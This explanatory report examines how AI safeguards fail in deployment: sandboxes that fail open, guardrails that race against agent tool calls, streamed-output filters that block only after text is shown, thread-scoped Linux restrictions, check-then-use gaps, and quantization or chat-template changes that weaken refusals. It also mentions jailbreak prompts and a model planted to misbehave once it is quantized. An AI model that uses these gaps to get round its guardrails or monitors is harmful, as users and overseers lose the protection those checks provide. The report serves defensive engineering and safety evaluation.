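Infrastructure software had these problems before coding agents existed. Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, lets administrators write network policies that restrict which containers may connect to each other. A separate network plugin enforces these policies, and according to the project's documentation, a policy has no effect if the cluster has no plugin that supports it. Kubernetes still accepts and stores the policy, so an administrator who lists the cluster's policies will see it and may assume that it works.

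On most Linux distributions, systemd starts and manages background services. It has many options for confining a service, including ProtectSystem, which makes system folders read-only. According to its manual, systemd turns off many of these options where the machine lacks the underlying mechanism. For instance, ProtectSystem does nothing if systemd runs inside a container that can't provide file-system namespaces. The same service file, even with every option switched on, may therefore confine a service less tightly on one server than on another.

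Landlock can provide partial protection. A program can check which version of Landlock the kernel has and then request only the restrictions that version supports. The kernel's documentation recommends this best-effort approach because developers can't know which kernel their users have. On an older kernel, the program still starts, but with fewer restrictions. For example, before Linux 6.2, a Landlock sandbox could stop a program from writing new text into a private document but not from emptying it, because Landlock could not restrict file truncation.

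NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox for coding agents lets the operator choose between two modes (NVIDIA, 2026). The best-effort mode uses whatever version of Landlock the kernel offers, while the hard-requirement mode fails if the required version is unavailable.

### The arguments for failing open and failing closed

Landlock's approach is easiest to defend. If a program required the newest kernel, its developers would have to either exclude people with older machines or ship them a version with no sandbox, and both seem worse than a sandbox with one restriction missing. This argument is weaker for an agent that drops its sandbox entirely, but still partly applies. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, so a user whose sandbox fails to start is technically no more exposed than the many users who never turned it on.

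Mixed fleets are another reason to fail open, since a strict setting locks out everyone on an unsupported system, as in the example of the 1,000 laptops. People may also switch off a strict tool's protections or move to a tool that has none. Zed gives this as a reason to balance security with convenience in its default settings, noting that "a disabled sandbox is not a very effective sandbox." Asking for approval instead also has a drawback, since people who click "approve" all day pay less attention to what they are approving.

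The main argument for failing closed is that people relax other oversight once they have a sandbox. If the sandbox is then missing, they are worse off than people who never had one and stayed careful. Turning the sandbox on also shows that someone wants it, which weakens the case for continuing without it.

Failing open also means that losing any prerequisite removes the protection. A system update that changes the rules on namespaces, or a new laptop image without bubblewrap, has the same effect as switching the sandbox off.

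Whether an agent should stop or continue with a warning depends mostly on what other safeguards remain. If a developer approves each command, continuing with a clear warning is reasonable. If the agent runs overnight with approval prompts off, nobody is there to read the warning, so only stopping preserves the guarantee. This is consistent with Anthropic's advice that users who disable prompts should always run the agent inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

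### Settings for organisations

An organisation can make this choice centrally instead of leaving it to each machine's defaults. Anthropic recommends that companies requiring Claude Code's sandbox deploy three settings together. One turns the sandbox on, failIfUnavailable stops Claude Code if the sandbox can't start, and setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false prevents the agent from retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox. Developers can't override these values. Since version 2.1.285, the combination also makes Claude Code ignore settings in a project's own files that would loosen the sandbox. This matters because a developer may have downloaded the project from a stranger.

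Under this policy, developers can still use their personal settings to exempt commands from the sandbox or add folders that commands may write to, and Anthropic provides no central way to prevent either. They can also turn on the weaker container mode unless the administrator explicitly forbids it.

For Windows machines, Anthropic suggests either using the company's device-management software to send the strict settings only to macOS and Linux machines, or moving Windows users to WSL2 or a container. If a company takes the first option and does nothing else, its Windows users will run the agent without a sandbox. The company will at least have chosen that gap deliberately, and it can list the affected machines.

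The central settings also have to reach the machine. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added a notice to its desktop app for sessions where the organisation's remotely managed settings have not loaded. Before that, a developer could have worked in such a session without this warning that the company's policy was missing.

Organisations have been able to control Copilot's firewall centrally since April 2026. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a setting that turns the firewall on or off for every repository (a project's store of code) or leaves the choice to each repository's administrators. The last option is the default, and repository administrators can also, by default, add their own approved addresses. An organisation that wants the same limits everywhere has to turn the firewall on centrally and stop administrators from adding addresses, and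 it still needs separate controls for MCP servers and Windows.

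## How do threads and parallel processing weaken guardrails?

A guardrail that is switched on, covers the right tool and returns the right result can still fail if the result comes too late. Agent software runs many tasks at once to save time, so the order of events can depend on how busy a server is. Some restrictions also apply only to the part of a program that requested them.

### Threads, tasks and races

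A thread is one sequence of instructions inside a running program. A program can have many threads, which share its memory and can run at the same time on different processor cores. An asynchronous task pauses while it waits for something, such as a model's reply, so that its thread can do other work. Agent software relies on both because it spends much of its time waiting for models and tools.

A race condition is a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two threads or tasks reaches a given step first. In a hypothetical example, a message asks an agent to delete customer records, and a guardrail starts checking the message just as the model starts working on it.

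| Time | Guardrail | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts checking the message | Model starts working |
| 400 ms | Still checking | Model calls the delete tool |
| 450 ms | Still checking | Tool deletes the records |
| 700 ms | Finds that the message is forbidden | Program stops the run |

The guardrail was right and the program obeyed it, a quarter of a second after the deletion. If the program had waited for the guardrail, the model would never have started, but every permitted request would have taken up to 700 ms longer. A check that runs beside an agent prevents an action only if this holds:

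time when the check ends < time when the action starts

Both times depend on the deployment environment. Suppose the developer tests with a small classifier that runs on the same machine, answers in 100 ms, and always finishes first. In production, the classifier is a shared remote service that sometimes takes a second, so the guardrail fails whenever the service is slow. A faster model would have the same effect, because its first tool call would come sooner. This dependence on timing makes races hard to find by testing. One race contributed to fatal overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine in the 1980s.

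### Checks that run beside the model

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose between the two arrangements. By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that by the time the guardrail trips, the model may already have consumed tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) or run tools. Setting runInParallel to false makes the guardrail finish before the model starts. OpenAI recommends this for developers who "prefer safety and cost over latency".

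The importance of the default depends on the agent's tools. If an agent can only search public documents, a late verdict wastes a little money. If it can send email or cancel orders, a late verdict may come after the agent has done something irreversible. A team might reasonably choose the parallel mode for a search agent and then, months later, give the agent a tool that sends email. The guarantee would then be much weaker, even though the guardrail's code and settings hadn't changed.

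Stopping an agent can also take longer than its developer expects. According to OpenAI's documentation, a run halts as soon as a guardrail trips. But GitHub user adeelmc reported that in version 0.1.0 of the Python package, traces showed tools running after the guardrail had raised its error. One report about an early version is weak evidence about the current one, but the difficulty is general. According to the documentation for Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, a cancellation can stop tools that haven't started yet when tools run one after another. When they run concurrently, all of them have already launched, and each has to check for the cancellation itself, so a tool without that check runs to the end.

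The parallel default is defensible because most messages to most agents are harmless, and a blocking check delays every user to stop a few. A parallel guardrail can still prevent the later steps of a forbidden task. For a chatbot with no tools, it works nearly as well as a blocking one, provided the program holds back the answer until the check finishes.

Developers can avoid the race and most of the delay by checking the tool call instead of the message. The SDK's tool guardrails can run before a particular tool executes, so the user waits only when the agent calls a tool that needs checking. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. The SDK can also pause a run until a person approves the call.

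Tool guardrails cover function tools that the developer defines, but not OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. The other guardrails don't reliably cover those tools, because input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer.

For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises reviewing each sensitive call before it runs and blocking the call if the review times out. Codex's reviewing agent already does this, but applications built on the Agents SDK don't inherit that protection, so integrators have to build an equivalent.

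Guardrails can also interfere with each other when they run in parallel. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language models, calls its checks rails and can run several at once. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for independent rails but warns that input rails which change the text can give wrong results because of race conditions. Suppose one rail removes account numbers from a message and another sends the message to an outside service for a safety check. If they run in parallel, the service may receive the account numbers, which it would not if the first rail finished before the second started.

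### Checks on streamed text

Chat products usually stream an answer, showing it as the model writes it. A filter can check each portion before showing it to the user, or let the text through and check it afterwards. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and NeMo Guardrails all offer both options.

| Product and mode | On by default? | What a user can see before a block | Delay avoided |
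|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, Asynchronous Filter | No | Harmful text, with a block signal within about 1,000 characters of it | All of the filter's delay |
| Bedrock Guardrails, asynchronous mode | No | Whatever the model produces before the scan finishes | All of the filter's delay |
| NeMo Guardrails, stream_first | Yes, once streaming with output checks is on | The whole chunk that contains the violation, 200 tokens by default | The time needed to check each chunk |

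In a sample from Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the opening words start to arrive before the stream stops with a finding of copyrighted material spanning nearly 1,000 characters. Microsoft warns that text flagged retroactively may not qualify for its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against some copyright claims. Customers who use the faster mode can therefore lose some legal protection as well.

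Bedrock can normally mask sensitive information, for example by replacing a phone number with a placeholder. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* states that masking isn't available in asynchronous mode. In that mode, the guardrail can still block later chunks once it finds inappropriate content.

The two services also differ in who can choose the faster mode. On Azure, only someone with permission to change filtering policies can choose it, and the choice applies to a whole deployment. On Bedrock, the application sets the mode in each request, so two features of one product could use the same guardrail with different timing. An auditor who looked only at the guardrail's policy would miss this difference.

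NeMo Guardrails has a stricter default. If a developer has configured output checks but not enabled streaming for them, a request for streamed text returns an error. The obvious fix is to set "enabled" to true. But according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, another option, stream_first, is on by default and sends each chunk to the user before the checks run. The fix therefore replaces a check of the complete answer before release with checks of each chunk after release. To have each chunk checked before release, the developer also has to turn stream_first off.

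NVIDIA's blog post *Stream Smarter and Safer* acknowledges that objectionable text may already have reached the user when a check fails, and leaves the application to deal with it. This is accurate when stream_first is on, but it is not quite consistent with the post's claim that chunk-by-chunk checking keeps partial answers from exposing unsafe content.

Even a filter that holds back every chunk for checking can miss things that a check of the whole answer would catch. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and says that chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but risk missing violations that span two chunks. With the default settings, each check covers 200 new tokens plus the last 50 from the chunk before, so no single check covers all of a passage that becomes recognisably harmful only over 300 tokens. Bedrock's agents have a similar setting for the interval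 between checks, which is 50 characters by default according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026).

Whether late blocking is good enough depends on the content and on who reads it. An insult that disappears after a second does limited harm. A leaked password or a dangerous instruction has done its damage once someone has read or copied it, and if the reader is a program that acts on each line as it arrives, removing the text afterwards doesn't undo those actions. Microsoft recommends that applications redact text when a delayed signal arrives, so the guarantee depends partly on the application's own display code. A web page can delete a paragraph, but a program that has already written it to a log file may have no code to remove it.

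Some teams will probably change modes without thinking of it as a safety decision. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular developer toolkit AI SDK, lists switching to the Asynchronous Filter among the solutions users have reported for slow, uneven streaming. Anyone who makes the switch sees text stream more smoothly and gets no error message.

A gateway, a program that passes requests on to model providers, can also change the timing. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a gateway that by default withholds the entire answer until the guardrail has scanned it, which is stricter than either of Bedrock's own modes. For chat and coding agents, where delay matters more, LiteLLM offers an audit mode that streams the text while the scan runs. So the same Bedrock policy can protect users before they see any text or only afterwards, depending on a setting in another company's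 software.

### Restrictions that belong to one thread

On Linux, the kernel attaches several security restrictions to individual threads, including the user identity a thread runs under, its seccomp filters and its Landlock rules. According to the kernel's guide *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), a thread's Landlock rules pass to any thread or program it starts afterwards, but not to sibling threads that already exist.

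An agent that sandboxes itself from one thread can leave its other threads unconfined. For example, an agent program might have eight worker threads, one of which applies the Landlock rules and records success in the log. The next shell command inherits the rules only if that same worker starts it, so the command could be confined on one run and unconfined on the next. Many programs create one worker per processor core, so a test on a single-core machine might never reveal the fault.

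Confining only some of a program's threads gives little protection against hostile code, because the threads share memory and code in a restricted thread can interfere with an unrestricted one. Salaün's guide notes that threads are not security boundaries.

The simplest remedy is to apply the restrictions before creating any other threads, so that every new thread inherits them. Tools such as bubblewrap largely avoid the problem because they set up the restrictions in a fresh process before starting the command. But a program that is already running many threads has to synchronise the restrictions across them, and Linux does this differently for each kind of restriction.

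- **User identity.** The standard C library handles this. When one thread changes its user, the library interrupts all the others and has them make the same change. Code that calls the kernel directly skips this step and changes only one thread.
- **Seccomp.** Since 2014 the kernel has had an option that applies a filter to every thread at once.
- **Landlock.** Until 2026, programs had to use a library technique like the one for user identity.

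Noack explains in *landlock*, the message accompanying the 2026 kernel change, that the Landlock workaround gave each thread the same rules but put it in its own Landlock domain, as if the threads belonged to different sandboxes. One Landlock rule stops a program from sending signals outside its domain, so with that rule on, threads of the same program could no longer signal each other. This caused problems for languages such as Go, whose programs are inherently multithreaded. The threads also appeared in security logs under different identifiers, which could confuse anyone reconstructing events.

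The change added the flag LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_TSYNC, which applies the rules to all threads together. It is dated 6 February 2026 in the Linux kernel's change history and appears on the *Landlock* page of the kernel documentation for version 7.0. The kernel first has every other thread prepare the new restrictions. New threads might start in the meantime, so it searches repeatedly until it finds no more. If preparation fails in any thread, none of them adopt the restrictions; otherwise, they all do. The flag also replaces any Landlock rules the other threads already had, so a thread with stricter rules would end up with those of the calling thread.

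On older kernels, which lack the flag, the kernel guide's sample code drops it and continues. The sample includes a prominent warning that only the calling thread and its children are then restricted. In Patchew's *landlock* (2026), an archived kernel discussion, a reviewer of that sample wrote that a program designed to rely on the flag must check the kernel's Landlock version and exit with an error if the kernel doesn't support it.

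That is stricter than Landlock's usual best-effort approach, but it seems right here. If the kernel can't synchronise threads, most of the program may run with no sandbox at all, even though the call that set it up returns success. That is worse than a kernel that can't restrict file truncation, which leaves one known hole in the sandbox.

### Context that does not follow the work

Programs often keep background information alongside a task, such as an identifier for the user's request or a list of functions to call when something happens. In Python, this information is called the context. If the context doesn't pass from one task to the next, the work continues but loses its connection to whatever was tracking it.

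In LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, guardrails that rely on callbacks can miss events in asynchronous code. Callbacks are functions that a developer registers to record or react to events at each step of a run. In asynchronous code on Python 3.10 or earlier, LangChain can't automatically pass callbacks to models or tools called from inside a developer's own tool or custom step, so the developer has to pass them by hand. LangChain's documentation describes forgetting to do this as a common reason for missing events. Python 3.11 removed the obstacle by letting programs specify the context when they create a task.

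An agent with this fault still gives the same answers, but its trace omits some of its model or tool calls, so a reviewer wouldn't see them. Any safety check attached as a callback would miss them too. Running the same code on Python 3.11 would restore the missing calls, so a claim that a trace is complete needs to specify the Python version.

Most Python installations have a global interpreter lock, which lets only one thread execute Python code at a time. Python 3.13 introduced an experimental build without the lock, known as free-threaded Python, and Python 3.14 made it an officially supported option.

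Multi-step checks can fail in threaded Python programs even with the global interpreter lock, which lets only one thread run Python code at a time. Suppose a guardrail allows an agent ten purchases and keeps a count. Python can switch threads between reading the count and updating it, so two threads can both read nine and both approve a purchase, bringing the total to eleven. Without the lock, threads can run Python code at the same time, so such faults may appear more often. Libraries partly written in C are more at risk, since some of them relied on the lock to protect their internal data.

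According to Python's documentation, if a free-threaded program loads a C extension that hasn't declared support for running without the global interpreter lock, Python turns the lock back on and prints a warning. Installing one extra package can therefore change how all of the program's threads run. According to the same documentation, a new thread in version 3.14 starts by default with a copy of its creator's context on the free-threaded build and with an empty context on the ordinary build. If a monitoring tool keeps its request identifier in the context and does nothing else to pass it on, it could follow work into new threads on the free-threaded build but lose it on the ordinary one.

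### Gaps between a check and its use

Even if a program checks something correctly, that thing can change before the program acts on it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and files are the classic example.

Anthropic faced a simpler version of this problem when designing Claude Cowork, which may open only the folders a user has shared. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. If the program checks the path before following the link, a link inside a shared folder can pass the check and then lead outside the folder. Anthropic's rule is to resolve links before validating the path, so that the check applies to the real destination.

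The right order is enough only while nothing else can change where the path leads, so Zed pins each file to make sure that the file it checks is the one it uses. Landlock works similarly, in that the kernel decides what a program may do with a file when the program opens it, not at each later read or write. So files opened before the sandbox starts stay usable afterwards. For example, a program that opens its password file and then restricts itself can still read the passwords.

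In some cases, the check always runs after the action it is supposed to control. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code that involved code running before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings could define a hook, so an attacker's command could run before the question appeared. Anthropic fixed all three by waiting for the user to accept before reading or running project settings. Faults like these are easier to catch than race conditions because the order is wrong on every machine and in every test.

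Human approval can leave a much longer gap between the check and the action. When an agent asks permission to run a build script, the person approves what the script contains at that moment. If a second agent is working in the same folder, it may edit the script before the first one runs it. OpenAI's SDK lets a developer save a paused run and resume it once an approval arrives, possibly hours later. The tool and its arguments will be the same, but the files they refer to may have changed. A developer can guard against this by storing a fingerprint of each relevant file with the approval request and having the tool work from a private copy that others can't edit. If the copy doesn't match the fingerprints, the system should ask for approval again.

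## Does compressing a model change what it refuses?

The protections described so far are programs that run around a model. Refusals come mainly from the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that turn a prompt into an answer. To save memory and time, operators often round these numbers to fewer bits before they deploy a model, which is called quantization. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the original's space, so a laptop or phone can run a model that would not otherwise fit in its memory.

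Developers often run their safety tests on the original model. Kaya (2026) writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that third parties often make 4-bit copies with a single command, and that people usually check only whether the copy is still capable.

### What rounding does to a decision

Four bits can represent 16 values. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the available values are −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. Compression rounds each weight to the nearest of these. The model then multiplies its weights by numbers computed from the prompt and adds up the results. The table shows this for four weights and two invented prompts.

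| Original weight | Rounded weight | Input from prompt A | Input from prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| −0.27 | −0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.58 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.46 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum with original weights** | | 0.53 | 2.37 |
| **Sum with rounded weights** | | 0.40 | 2.20 |

Suppose the model refuses when the sum is above 0.5. The original refuses both prompts, but the rounded copy refuses only B. Rounding changed B's sum more than A's (0.17 versus 0.13), but A's original sum was much closer to 0.5.

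If e stands for the rounding errors and x for the inputs, then:

change in the sum = e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ

The margin is the distance between the original sum and the boundary. A decision flips only if the change moves the sum towards the boundary by more than the margin.

Earlier research that Kaya cites found that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply and on one direction in the model's internal activity. A small disturbance in the right place could therefore change whether a real model refuses, even though no single sum decides it. Kaya also cites a 2026 workshop paper by Razan and Shivam, which found that 4-bit rounding breaks the refusals that were weakest in the original model.

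*On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026) found the same pattern in systems that check a speaker's identity. In one system with 2-bit weights, nearly one in four of the closest decisions changed for the worse, while clear decisions rarely did.

The measured effect of compression depends heavily on the test prompts. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) studied a small decision-making model and found that only 4% of items from the model's own task family had a margin below one, compared with 59% in public test sets. That difference explained much of why the same compression flipped more decisions on the public sets. Similarly, a safety test made up of blatantly harmful requests could miss changes that a test of ambiguous or disguised requests would find.

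### How far refusals move

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct on harmful instructions from a collection called AdvBench, before and after 4-bit compression with a common method, AWQ. Across six settings that control how the model picks its words, compression raised compliance by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points for Llama and by 5.7 to 7.5 points for Gemma. The paper also contains the most dramatic figure, a rise in Llama's compliance from 0.3% to 42.4%, but this compares results from two different tests. The 42.4% comes from the harder test, which varied the word-picking settings, and the uncompressed model already complied with 25.1% of the instructions under the same setting.

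The other three methods in *Q-resafe* also train the model further, which can make a model refuse less often even without compression. After training on ten harmful examples, the uncompressed Llama complied with 50% of requests, while the 4-bit versions complied with 71–85%.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found larger losses. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Of the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, a similar 4-bit method, seven had refusal rates on AdvBench 12 to 68 percentage points lower, while their quality scores held steady or improved. When an AI judge scored the responses, the largest drop was 57 points rather than 68. By the same judge's scoring, Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular for running models locally, never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points.

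Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found more mixed results in *Jagged Robustness*. They tested Qwen3-4B on 300 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench and had another model judge the replies. The original complied with 44, a plain 4-bit version with 57, and an AWQ version with 33. On a test of willingness to deceive, the plain 4-bit version complied with 161 of 300 requests, compared with 128 for the original. They give no confidence intervals. A difference of 13 requests in 300 could be chance, but the larger increase on the deception test is less likely to be.

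In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) also tested Qwen3-4B, using a different 4-bit method and 313 other harmful prompts. The share of harmful replies was 4.8% before and after compression. None of their six models gave more harmful replies at 4 bits, and the share of refusals stayed level or rose slightly. But in several models, internal signals of willingness to comply shifted towards dangerous prompts, which might matter under a stronger attack.

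Kaya ran two tests on three models of 3–4 billion parameters, before and after compression. The first supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued it. In this test, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests before compression and 24.2% after. The second used 400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around refusals, and let the model begin its own reply. In this test, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8% after compression. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

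Differences in scoring explain some of the disagreement. The Qwen2.5-3B increase was 6.2 points when scored by an AI judge and 19.4 points (margin of error 6 to 33) when Kaya labeled the replies. In Kadadekar's study, a keyword search for refusals and an AI judge differed by as much as 65 points on the same replies.

### Is it the rounding, or any error of that size?

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) concludes that compression "systematically degrades guardrails" by suppressing a safety signal inside the model. If so, rounding the weights should consistently reduce refusals. Alternatively, refusals may be fragile, and any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would affect them in the same way.

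Kaya tested the second possibility by building altered copies of the two models that had shifted. Some copies contained the real rounding errors in a shuffled order, and others contained random errors of the same size. A "mirror" copy reversed the sign of every real error, and two more scaled the real errors to half and double their size. The table shows how far each copy's compliance moved from the original's, in percentage points.

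| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror of the real errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Real errors at half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real errors at double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M, 4-bit | −1.2 | +2.5 |
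| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The average change in refusals across the random copies is close to zero, while the effect of the real errors grows with their size and appears to reverse when their signs are flipped. This is good evidence that the particular pattern of rounding errors determines whether refusals rise or fall. Random errors can still have an effect, since refusals in individual random copies of Llama changed by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Six copies per model is also a small sample, and neither mirror result is statistically significant by itself.

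A formula helps to show how rounding can push refusals in either direction. According to *Sirius-Tiamat*, a study of 16 language models by Wu and colleagues found that compression changes a decision's margin roughly like this:

new margin ≈ c × old margin + b

Here c is usually below one. Suppose a positive margin means refusal. Multiplying the margins by c moves every decision closer to the boundary but changes none of them, so only adding b can change a decision. If c is 0.8 and b is −0.2, every refusal with a margin below 0.25 becomes compliance. If b is +0.2 instead, some compliant answers become refusals. *Sirius-Tiamat* reports a different pattern in its own model, where margins shifted downwards and became noisier but did not shrink.

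More refusals do not necessarily mean a safer model. Some of the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B's apparent gain in safety hurt legitimate users, because it also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% for the original.

Knowing the compression format isn't enough to predict the effect on refusals either. The refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B fell by 21–23 percentage points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions. In Kaya's test, an AWQ version of the same model showed no significant change, and a GPTQ version's rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.2 points. The two studies used different conversion software, prompts and scoring, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference.

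Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* that different 3–4-bit quantization methods make their largest errors on much the same pieces of ordinary text, with an average correlation of 0.82. This is compatible with Kaya's result, because two methods can disturb the same prompts by similar amounts and still push them towards opposite sides of the boundary between refusing and complying.

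### Do quality scores give a warning?

Kadadekar compared refusals with three common measures of answer quality and found that quality scores can't stand in for safety tests. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8 points higher on BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference, while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 68 points. A team that ran safety tests only on versions with poor quality scores would have approved this one without testing its safety.

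Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, has the same weakness. Kaya's Llama copy with half-size errors predicted text almost as well as the original, but its jailbreak compliance rate was already 5.8 points lower. MXFP4, the format that harmed prediction most, left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour in the first test almost unchanged.

Operators can also compress the KV cache, the working memory a model builds as it reads a conversation. They do this in the serving software, so the model file stays the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 320 harmful prompts. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B's overall refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, even though the model complied with 12% of the prompts it had originally refused. In another test, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

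Quality tests catch a model that compression has broken altogether, but safety failures are harder to catch when the model still writes well. When Agnihotri and colleagues compressed Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits, its measured compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78%, but 42% of its replies were repetitive nonsense. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), a compression method called SmoothQuant made nearly all of Gemma-7B's replies invalid, while two other methods, AWQ and GPTQ, changed its rate of safe answers by less than one point.

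Looking inside a compressed model has not so far been a reliable way to tell whether it has lost refusals. Kadadekar measured the internal direction linked to refusal and found it almost unchanged in every compressed version, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Changes in how refusals begin were more informative. A score based on them flagged all ten versions whose refusals fell without a matching fall in quality, and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions. Kadadekar tuned the score on the same data, so it would need recalibrating before being used elsewhere.

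### The chat template

Refusals also depend on the chat template, the layout that marks where the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. Developers train a model to refuse in conversations that follow its template. The program that runs the model applies the template, so a phone app or third-party server can alter it without changing the weights. The developer teendifferent reports in *Open-Source LLM Safety Vulnerabilities* that Gemma and Qwen models answered harmful requests when a program left the template out, though this is one person's account.

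A template can contain text as well as layout. Kaya notes that Qwen2.5's template adds a default system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and that Llama's inserts the current date, which Kaya had to hold constant to make test runs comparable. A third-party app that drops or replaces the default instructions runs the model under conditions that the model's developer may never have tested.

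Compression can also damage a model's ability to follow the chat template. Kaya's MXFP4 version of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end its reply and went on to invent a message from the user in 10.5% of replies to 200 harmless prompts. None of the other versions tested did this. The failure continued when Kaya converted the rounded weights back to a 16-bit format, so the rounding caused it, not the software that ran the model. An agent that carried on from such a reply could act on a request that nobody had made.

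### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round less. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the compliance rate significantly, but they need nearly twice the memory of the 4-bit ones. In the test with a supplied start, 8-bit rounding still changed the judged result for 3–10% of prompts, in both directions, so a single changed refusal is weak evidence of whether a model has become less safe overall.

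In *Q-resafe*, Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the original and compressed models, then retrain the compressed one to prefer the original's answers. To save time and preserve quality, they update only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. A 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B complied with 42.2% of harmful requests. Updating 20% of its weights cut this to 13.9% and took 0.5 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). Updating 60% cut it to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU-hours, and updating all of them cut it to 1.6% in 2.1 GPU-hours.

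For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the retraining and kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits, which uses some of the memory that compression saved. Compliance was then at most 1.3 points higher than the original model's in every setting they tested. They also checked that the repaired models still answered ordinary questions well, but those checks might not reveal a model that had started refusing harmless requests because they sound dangerous.

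*MOMAT* (2026) retrieves relevant safety examples from a database when a request arrives and gives them to the compressed model, without changing its weights. This kind of repair is part of the deployment environment, because someone who copies only the model file doesn't get the database.

An attacker can also exploit compression deliberately, by publishing a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it.

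### What small models can show about large ones

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *MOMAT* reports that compression raised a 7-billion-parameter model's compliance with harmful requests by 3.0 to 4.4 points on two test sets, but slightly lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's compliance. It attributes the difference to the spare capacity of larger models, which is plausible, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The KV-cache study included models of up to 72 billion parameters and found no number of bits that was safe for all of them.

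The largest hosted models differ in other ways too. Their developers may train them to tolerate rounding, and none of Kaya's tests cover models trained this way. Developers may also run their safety tests on the compressed version that customers use, so the results would already reflect compression. Hosted products also usually have guardrails outside the model, which could catch some of the requests that the compressed model no longer refuses.

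The small-model studies show that compression can change what a model refuses while its answers look as good as before. They can't show how often this happens in a hosted service, where outsiders usually can't see what numerical precision the operator uses or when it changes. A customer would have to ask the operator whether it ran its safety tests at the precision it now uses.

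## Can batch size or the type of chip change a model's answer?

Two servers running a model with identical weights can answer the same prompt differently. Chips round as they calculate, so the order of the calculations can affect the result, and that order depends on the type of chip and how many requests share it. The resulting errors are usually much smaller than those from compression, but occasionally one changes a word, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

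### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores each number with a limited count of digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, the values available near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and the order of a sum can change its result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

Many language models calculate in BF16, a 16-bit number format much coarser than the 32-bit format, FP32. The next value BF16 can hold after 1 is about 1.008. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.008. If it adds each small number to 1 in turn, the total rounds back to 1 both times. In FP32, both orders give the same answer.

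### From a busy server to a different word

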